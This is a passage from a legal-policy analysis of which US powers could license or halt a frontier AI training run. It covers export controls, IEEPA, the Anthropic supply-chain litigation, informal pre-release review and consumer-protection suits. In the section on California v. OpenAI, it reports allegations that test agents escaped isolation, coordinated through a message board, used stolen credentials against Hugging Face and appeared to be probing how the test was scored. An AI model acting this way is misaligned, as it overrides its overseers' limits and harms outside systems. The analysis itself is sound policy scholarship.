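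This rule is legally much sounder than the June order against Anthropic. BIS set a numerical threshold, named the countries it was worried about and asked for comments, though only after the rule had taken effect. It also avoided most of the argument over whether remote use is an export. The rule shows that a government can use its control over chips to regulate what a data centre does with them years after the sale.

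The rule depends on chips being abroad, so an official could not use it to control training in Texas. In export law, an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within a single foreign country. In June, BIS guidance described a related chip requirement as covering all destinations "outside the United States", according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas for an American company is outside these controls.

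Moving the run abroad might not bring it under them either. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it excludes qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter submits reports. The rule was meant to stop people evading existing controls "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

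The rule also formally removed the Commerce Control List entry for model weights, which was the only published control that mentioned weights. The government had restricted Anthropic's models by letter five months earlier.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit transactions after he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. It is best known for economic sanctions, in which an order forbids a class of dealings and the Treasury Department licenses exceptions. A regulator of AI training would want a similar system that bans runs above a certain size and grants permits for the ones it approves.

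The act covers only dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government's best argument would rest on the statute's phrase "any interest", which courts in sanctions cases have read to include interests short of legal ownership. Frontier developers have raised money from sovereign wealth funds in Singapore and the Gulf. If one of these funds owned part of the Texas company, the government could claim that the fund had an interest in the chips.

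This argument is not very convincing. A shareholder does not ordinarily own a company's equipment, and under Treasury's sanctions policy a company is blocked automatically only if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. The company could also buy the investor out. Declaring an emergency also requires a threat that comes largely from outside the country, so theft of the weights by foreign spies would count, but a fear that the model might escape its developer's control would not.

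The closest anyone has come to regulating training under IEEPA was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have applied to American customers. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office a year later.

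IEEPA's exemption for informational materials has already limited the law's use against technology companies. In 2020 a federal judge relied on the exemption to block Trump's order against TikTok, because the app's users were sharing videos and other information across borders. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a model's answers to foreign users. The exemption would be less help in defending a training run, which sends nothing abroad.

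Under the 2026 tariff decision, the president could not use the act to tax large training runs, even those that foreigners pay for, but he could still forbid a foreign company from paying for one.

### Radio stations and nuclear secrets

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a declared national emergency, along with other devices whose electromagnetic radiation could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Computers emit only a little radiation, so this power probably doesn't cover a data centre. Another part of the section lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a state or threat of war. He might be able to use it to cut a data centre's network connections, but a training run that already had its data could continue without them.

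The secrecy rule in the Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive* in 1979, is a somewhat better fit. If a model could supply a design for a nuclear weapon, the government might argue that its weights contained secret information and restrict who could have them. This argument would not apply to a model whose main danger was hacking, and a developer could weaken it by removing nuclear information from the training data.

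### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In early 2026, the government tried a different kind of pressure, using its procurement laws. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude information technology if someone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. An older statute, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, gives the Pentagon a similar power but refers to the risk that an "adversary" will do these things.

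The dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for most purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use." On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services.

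Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

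Anthropic sued in two courts because the two statutes have different routes to judicial review. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims under section 3252, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining reason for the measures was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. The judge held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, that the government should have heard from the company first, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk.

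The judge also thought the DPA threat undermined the government's case. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he labelled it a danger. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after announcing the ban.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the 2018 act, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing government tasks. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation that was still under way. In the majority's view, the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because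 the company had lost the business by refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

The wording of the two statutes partly explains the difference. The 2018 act refers to "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The two courts also gave different weight to the facts. The California judge described one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem Anthropic had worked to fix in its ordinary commercial version. She also found that the company had no technical way to enforce its contract limits on the Pentagon.

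The appeals court's reading still seems too broad. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" might cover restrictions that a supplier announces openly, but it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggest hidden and hostile acts. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer tell what might make them a risk.

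On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The California judgment concerned a different statute, so the September ruling did not overturn it.

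Neither statute lets the government stop a company from training a model. But if the September ruling stands, officials could demand a contract term about training, such as advance notice of large runs, and try to exclude a company that refused. They would have to connect the term to the safety of the government's own systems. The threat of exclusion would matter to a company with large military contracts but not to the one in Texas, which sells nothing to the government.

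### Presidential orders without a statute

A president who found all these laws inadequate might order the run to stop anyway. The leading case on such orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

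Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which judged the president's power by what Congress had done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the result is uncertain and may depend on events. When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had passed other laws on taking over private property and Truman had not followed them.

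One of those laws, the DPA, then included a power to requisition property, but the government's lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that power expire the following year, so a president who wanted to take over a data centre today would have even less statutory support than Truman had.

To defend an order to halt the Texas run, the government would argue that Congress's silence on AI training leaves the president some room to act. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), where the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although no statute clearly allowed it. But that decision relied on a long history of presidents settling claims with foreign governments while Congress went along, and presidents have no such history of stopping private computations.

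The developer would reply that Congress has not been silent, because it let the requisition power lapse, limited IEEPA to foreign interests and attached conditions to the control of civilian materials. The developer probably has the better argument, unless the president can show an attack or other immediate danger.

A company might win in court too late for the ruling to help much. Truman's officials kept control of the steel mills for 55 days, from the seizure on 8 April to the Supreme Court's decision on 2 June. A similar delay could set back a 29-day training run by more time than the run needs to finish. An emergency ruling might come sooner, and the company could resume from its last saved copy of the model, but a rival might be ahead by then.

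### The powers applied to the Texas run

The table assumes that the company owns its chips, has no foreign investors and does no business with the government.

| Power | Could it license the run? | Could it halt the run? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 | No | No | It only provides information |
| DPA section 708 | No, but rivals could agree on limits | Only if the company agrees | Nobody has to join |
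| DPA priorities | No | Probably not | The company does not sell computing time |
| DPA allocations | Perhaps, through conditions on scarce chips | Perhaps, if defence needs the chips | The danger of a model is not a shortage |
| November 2026 chip rule | No | No | The chips are in the United States |
| IEEPA | No | No | No foreign interest in the property |
| Communications Act, section 606 | No | No | Cutting communications would not stop the run |
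| Atomic Energy Act | No | Only if the model holds nuclear secrets | It covers one subject |
| Supply-chain exclusion | No | No | The company is not a supplier |
| Presidential order alone | Probably not | Perhaps briefly, until a court rules | *Youngstown* |

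## Voluntary review before release

Officials can get many of the effects of a licence just by asking. Suppose a fire inspector asks a restaurant owner to delay opening until the inspector has looked around. No law requires the owner to wait, but the same inspector will later decide whether the kitchen passes, so the owner waits. A request works like a licence when companies wait for an answer because they expect trouble if they don't.

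Since June 2026, the Trump administration has asked frontier developers to let it examine their most capable models before release. It presents this as voluntary cooperation, while critics on the left and right call it licensing.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control order against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review for any "covered frontier model".

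The order does not define that term. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The decision is based on classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

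Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", the first outside organisations to get it. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order has no procedure for approving a public launch.

Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This is narrower than a promise not to license, because it only prevents officials from relying on section 3 for that power, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department undercut the spirit of the order when it restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, but it did not breach the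 order's terms.

The review could easily miss a dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer might decline to take part or officials might define covered models too narrowly.

### The GPT-5.6 launch

OpenAI's next release came before officials had finished designing the framework. On 26 June the company introduced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which is Sol. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a "limited preview" at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a social media post and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

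About 20 partners got access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called them "government-approved", but OpenAI's wording shows only that the government knew who they were.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the report and argues that this made government approval of public releases a formal practice. "Formal" is too strong, since nobody had published a procedure. But OpenAI seems to have waited for permission to move from trusted partners to the public, although the executive order included no request for review at that step.

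### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House met the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and settled the voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the framework was secret. The administration had still not published it in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

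Later in August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. A published list of hacking tasks might help attackers, and a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. Those reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, such as how long a review may take or who makes the final decision. Without seeing those rules, a company cannot show that officials treated it differently from a competitor.

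### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new official name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic signed for their companies. Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed.

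Most of the text appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company committed itself to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
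3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord gives the government no access to models and no say over their release. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objected that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argued that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight. The accord's wording supports Wheeler's argument. Auditors are to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak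 controls could pass if they worked as planned.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone. In its view, the president now decides what standards frontier models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them, all without explicit authority from Congress. The center worries about favouritism and gives a hypothetical example in which officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee.

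Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute reached much the same diagnosis in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress can oversee it. Nobody outside the AI process knows what made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. Londoño warned that officials with this much discretion could punish companies for political reasons.

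Both think tanks want Congress to replace the arrangement. Londoño dislikes pre-approval in general and wants a narrow statute limited to significant risks. The center would give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

The administration rejects the comparison with licensing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some people outside the government also thought the June order was a workable start. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order had created the basic structure a good system would need, and that its main failing was not making the structure mandatory. The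 order against Anthropic came a week after that article and made the structure look much less optional.

The scheme is not licensing in the strict sense, because OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The government would probably have needed another export-control letter to stop the launch, with the same legal weaknesses as the first. The scheme also depends on officials knowing whom to ask.

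For the largest developers, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the first letter had taken Anthropic's models offline within hours. "Licensing in fact" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. But one launch is weak evidence about a whole system, and the secrecy makes it hard to find more.

### Fear or agreement

Companies might cooperate with a review because they agree with it or because they fear the consequences of refusing. Their cooperation with testing is poor evidence that they fear refusing, because developers accepted government tests before anyone threatened them. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced expanded agreements of this kind, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier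 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Developers also hold back models on their own. Anthropic withheld the original Mythos from the public over safety concerns in the spring, before the executive order. The day after the September accord, Google announced that it would release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts to keep hackers from misusing it (eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

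In June OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argued for a government role on the grounds that the federal government has capabilities no company can match, such as access to classified intelligence. A company that supports a public framework set by Congress may still resent a private one set by the White House.

OpenAI's change of plan is better evidence. It had spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6's safeguards and was preparing an open launch. It dropped the open launch two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, while Fable was still offline. The change shows that the request mattered, but not why. OpenAI may have thought that officials had a reasonable concern, or that good relations with them were worth a short delay.

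The most direct evidence would be what officials told the company in private. If they mentioned export controls in the same conversation as the request, fear would be the natural explanation. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS came close to linking the two publicly in July when he mentioned the bureau's "tools".

The scheme would also look much more voluntary if a developer declined the review, launched its model and suffered no consequences, but no such refusal is public. A developer with few foreign customers and no federal contracts has less to fear from refusing, so if it cooperated as readily as OpenAI, agreement would be a more likely reason than fear of the consequences.

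On the present evidence, the companies probably accept the testing willingly but have more mixed feelings about letting officials influence the launch date. The order against Anthropic must have made it harder to say no.

### The law on informal pressure

The First Amendment limits what officials can achieve through informal pressure. In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading but gave it no power to ban anything. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, asked for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done, and the distributor stopped selling the books.

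The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which the distributor was free to ignore. The Court answered that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that supervises insurers. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018 and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the NRA to pursue its claim because these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment.

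An official may still criticise a company or try to persuade it. The justices distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone and authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

By those measures, the request to OpenAI looks fairly coercive. The Commerce Department claimed authority over frontier models and had just used it against a competitor. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* both involved officials who wanted to suppress speech, whereas the public evidence suggests the officials in June were worried about hacking. A developer would have to show that releasing a model is protected speech and that the government's reasons did not justify the pressure. If no constitutional right is at stake, courts have no comparable rule against an official who mentions a power the agency really has.

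A company could much more easily challenge pressure over a model's opinions. The Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly make release conditional on changes to what a model says. If a company could prove such a demand, *Vullo* would greatly strengthen its case.

### Why companies that comply rarely sue

In both Supreme Court cases, one company gave in and another party sued. The Rhode Island distributor dropped the books, and the publishers sued. Lloyd's agreed to stop insuring the NRA's programmes, and the NRA sued. The same thing happened in June 2026, when Anthropic negotiated with the government and one of its customers went to court.

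A company usually gets what it wants sooner by complying than by suing. OpenAI waited 12 days, far less than an ordinary lawsuit takes, and it will need the goodwill of the same officials for its next model. A request also gives a judge little to review, and the executive order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

The difficulty for outsiders is proving that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such material and had started doing so before the officials got involved. A customer who could not get GPT-5.6 would have been better placed to prove causation, since OpenAI publicly gave the government's request as its reason for the delay. But the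 delay ended before such a case could have got far.

Winning may not bring much either. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

The FDA's letters about cloning also discouraged work without producing a decision that anyone took to court. But the FDA told researchers which application they needed and which laws it was relying on, so critics could argue about the statutes. Critics have much less to dispute when the government cites no statute and keeps its framework private.

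### What the scheme covers of the Texas run

The company in Texas could ignore the executive order. The order provides for 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, and this company plans no release. The company could ask the NSA whether its unfinished model was covered, but nobody can require it to ask, and a finding that the model was covered would not stop the training run. The threshold would also be a poor trigger for controlling training, because officials can't test a model's hacking abilities until much of the training is done.

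The accord reaches further because its first layer applies during training. A company that signs it promises to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during the run, apparently even if it never intends to release the model. If the monitoring found something alarming, the company's own staff and directors would decide whether to stop. The Texas company has not signed, and even if it had, the accord would give no official the power to approve or halt the run.

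## Consumer-protection and state law as a means of stopping a developer

Laws against deceiving or endangering the public apply whatever technology a company uses, and a developer cannot opt out of them as it can a voluntary review. Officials who use these laws avoid arguing over whether a model is a drug, an export or a scarce material, but they have to prove that the company misled or harmed people, or is about to.

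### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A 1983 FTC policy statement defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A developer that advertises constant monitoring of its models but doesn't carry it out could break this rule even if nothing goes wrong. But it could comply by withdrawing the advertisement, so deception gives the FTC only a weak reason to interfere with training.

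Unfairness is more promising because it depends on the injury a practice causes or is likely to cause, not on what the company said. The injured people don't have to be customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied the ban on unfair practices to a website that let users create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to take money from the accounts of people who had never visited the site. A developer whose model attacks strangers' computers could be in a similar position, even if it has never sold the model.

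The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge, which may take years, or ask a federal court for an injunction when it believes a company is violating the law or "is about to violate" it. In principle, the agency could act before a training run starts. It would have to persuade a judge that the run was likely to injure consumers and that the injury would outweigh the benefits, which would be hard to prove before the model exists.

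### Hotels and patient records

The FTC has already extended section 5 to a technology that Congress could not have foreseen when it wrote the law. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times. They stole card details from more than 619,000 customers and made at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC sued Wyndham, alleging that its weak security was an unfair practice.

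In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), Wyndham argued, much as the tobacco companies had, that Congress would not have passed several narrower laws on data security if the FTC already had general authority over the subject. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this argument because the newer laws added duties and powers without contradicting the FTC's older authority. The court also thought that a company hacked repeatedly could hardly complain that it had no warning its security might be unlawful.

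The FTC did less well against LabMD, a small company that tested samples for cancer. An employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the company's carelessness was unfair but threw out the order because it did not prohibit any specific act, so a court could not have determined whether LabMD had violated it.

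Under the LabMD ruling, an FTC order to "train models safely" would probably be too vague to enforce, whereas an order to keep test models off the internet, or not to train at all, would be clear. The order must also be reasonably related to the practice that broke the law. If the FTC proved only that a developer's test environment leaked, a court would expect an order about test environments. To justify a ban on training, the agency would have to prove that the training itself was causing the injury or was likely to cause it.

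### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has made companies destroy models they had already trained. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested Facebook users' data by deception, and in 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived from it. Everalbum, a photo-storage app, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures. Under a 2021 settlement it had to delete the models it had developed with those pictures. A 2022 settlement imposed a similar requirement on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data through an app without proper parental consent.

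These orders apply to a model's weights, which very few of the powers available to American officials do. They also remove the incentive to train a model first and deal with any violation later. But in each case the violation was in how the company got the data or what it told people about it. The FTC would have no such ground for acting against a developer that trained a dangerous model on lawfully obtained text.

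The agency's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, barring the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used the technology in its shops to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers. This is the closest the FTC has come to halting a company's own use of an AI system, and the case depended on harm to customers whom staff had followed, searched or accused.

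None of these orders has had a serious test in court, because Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the other companies settled. A frontier developer whose model cost billions of dollars would have a strong reason to contest such an order.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. It concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. A regulator that takes this view would find it difficult to act against a model over how someone might misuse it.

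### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

By autumn 2026 the FTC was more interested in AI safety. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating the two companies, and the agency soon confirmed it. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. According to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which retold an account from a single unnamed source, each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

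The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies promised with what they did. Answers to its questions about incidents could also support an unfairness case. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

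To restrict either company, the FTC would still have to bring a case, and the most likely result would be a settlement that requires security measures and outside audits for many years. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but breaking an order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. A settlement would therefore give the FTC much more control over the company than it has now.

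### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is unusual because it is mainly about how the company develops and tests models rather than the products it sells.

The case rests on an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents had been communicating through a message board,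 and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days and involved some 17,600 actions (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI found out days later from Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the company had missed signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping, and that it deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during training and experiments. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that in one case agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems.

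California relies on two old, general laws. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Its nuisance law lets public officials stop activities that interfere with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

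He wants an injunction against the unlawful practices, an order to end the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to repay money that people lost (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) and, according to Boone, to give up profits from the practices. The injunction matters more than the penalties, which may amount to little for a company of OpenAI's size unless a judge counts violations by the number of people misled.

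OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. It pointed to its published technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards across its research systems. It also said it would keep working with the attorney general. Bonta, however, said OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

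Pointing to other companies with the same problem is a weak defence, because a common business practice can still be unfair. The new safeguards are a better defence, because they affect whether a judge needs to order anything.

The deception claim is probably the easiest to prove. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for by the Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. A judge can compare the policy with OpenAI's internal records.

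The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Bloomberg Government's *Abuse of Public Nuisance Tort Litigation Is the Real Nuisance* sets out critics' objection to such cases, which is that nuisance law traditionally covered misuse of land and damage to public resources, not making or selling lawful products. Courts are divided. A California appeals court held paint companies liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to treat opioid marketing as a nuisance.

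But the objection hardly fits this case. The critics' example of a proper nuisance is a factory that dumps toxic waste into a river. Agents that escape from a company's laboratory and attack its neighbours are more like the waste than the paint. OpenAI had not sold the models, and its customers did nothing wrong.

### Could an injunction stop training?

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. That wording does not exempt training or internal use, so a judge could in principle restrain either one. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone lost money to get an injunction.

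Bonta would first have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was deceptive, unfair or a nuisance. For a nuisance, the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing the harm against the activity's usefulness. He would then have to show that the conduct is likely to continue. OpenAI will say that it has fixed the problem, and the state will point to the 80 incidents. The main obstacle to a halt is the final requirement, that the order fit the violation.

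The agents did their damage during testing, when they could run programs and look for ways onto the network. A model in pretraining has no tools for doing either, but developers often let a model take actions during reinforcement learning. The July evidence would support an order to isolate and monitor any model that can act, and perhaps to suspend work with such models until an outside expert has checked the safeguards. It would not easily support an order to stop pretraining, because the state would have to prove that creating a more capable model is itself dangerous, however carefully the company contains it.

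Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups made that broader argument in a lawsuit under the same law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies cannot control what they are building and have no realistic plan to prevent the harm. Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate that there is a 25 percent chance AI's future goes "really, really badly."

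Four nonprofits want a judge to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems as of 12 November 2026, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). They also want a ban on AI systems that autonomously conduct research aimed at building more capable AI. If they won, the result would be very close to a halt order on frontier training, without any official having asked for it. No defendant had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

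The groups probably won't win that order. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost their own money or property. California's highest court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it let a doctors' association count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as a loss. But the groups would still need to connect their own costs to the companies' conduct. Hetzscholdt, who finds much of their evidence persuasive, objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as a complete lack of control. Nobody can predict with certainty how aircraft and medicines will behave, but people use them because there are ways to test and monitor them.

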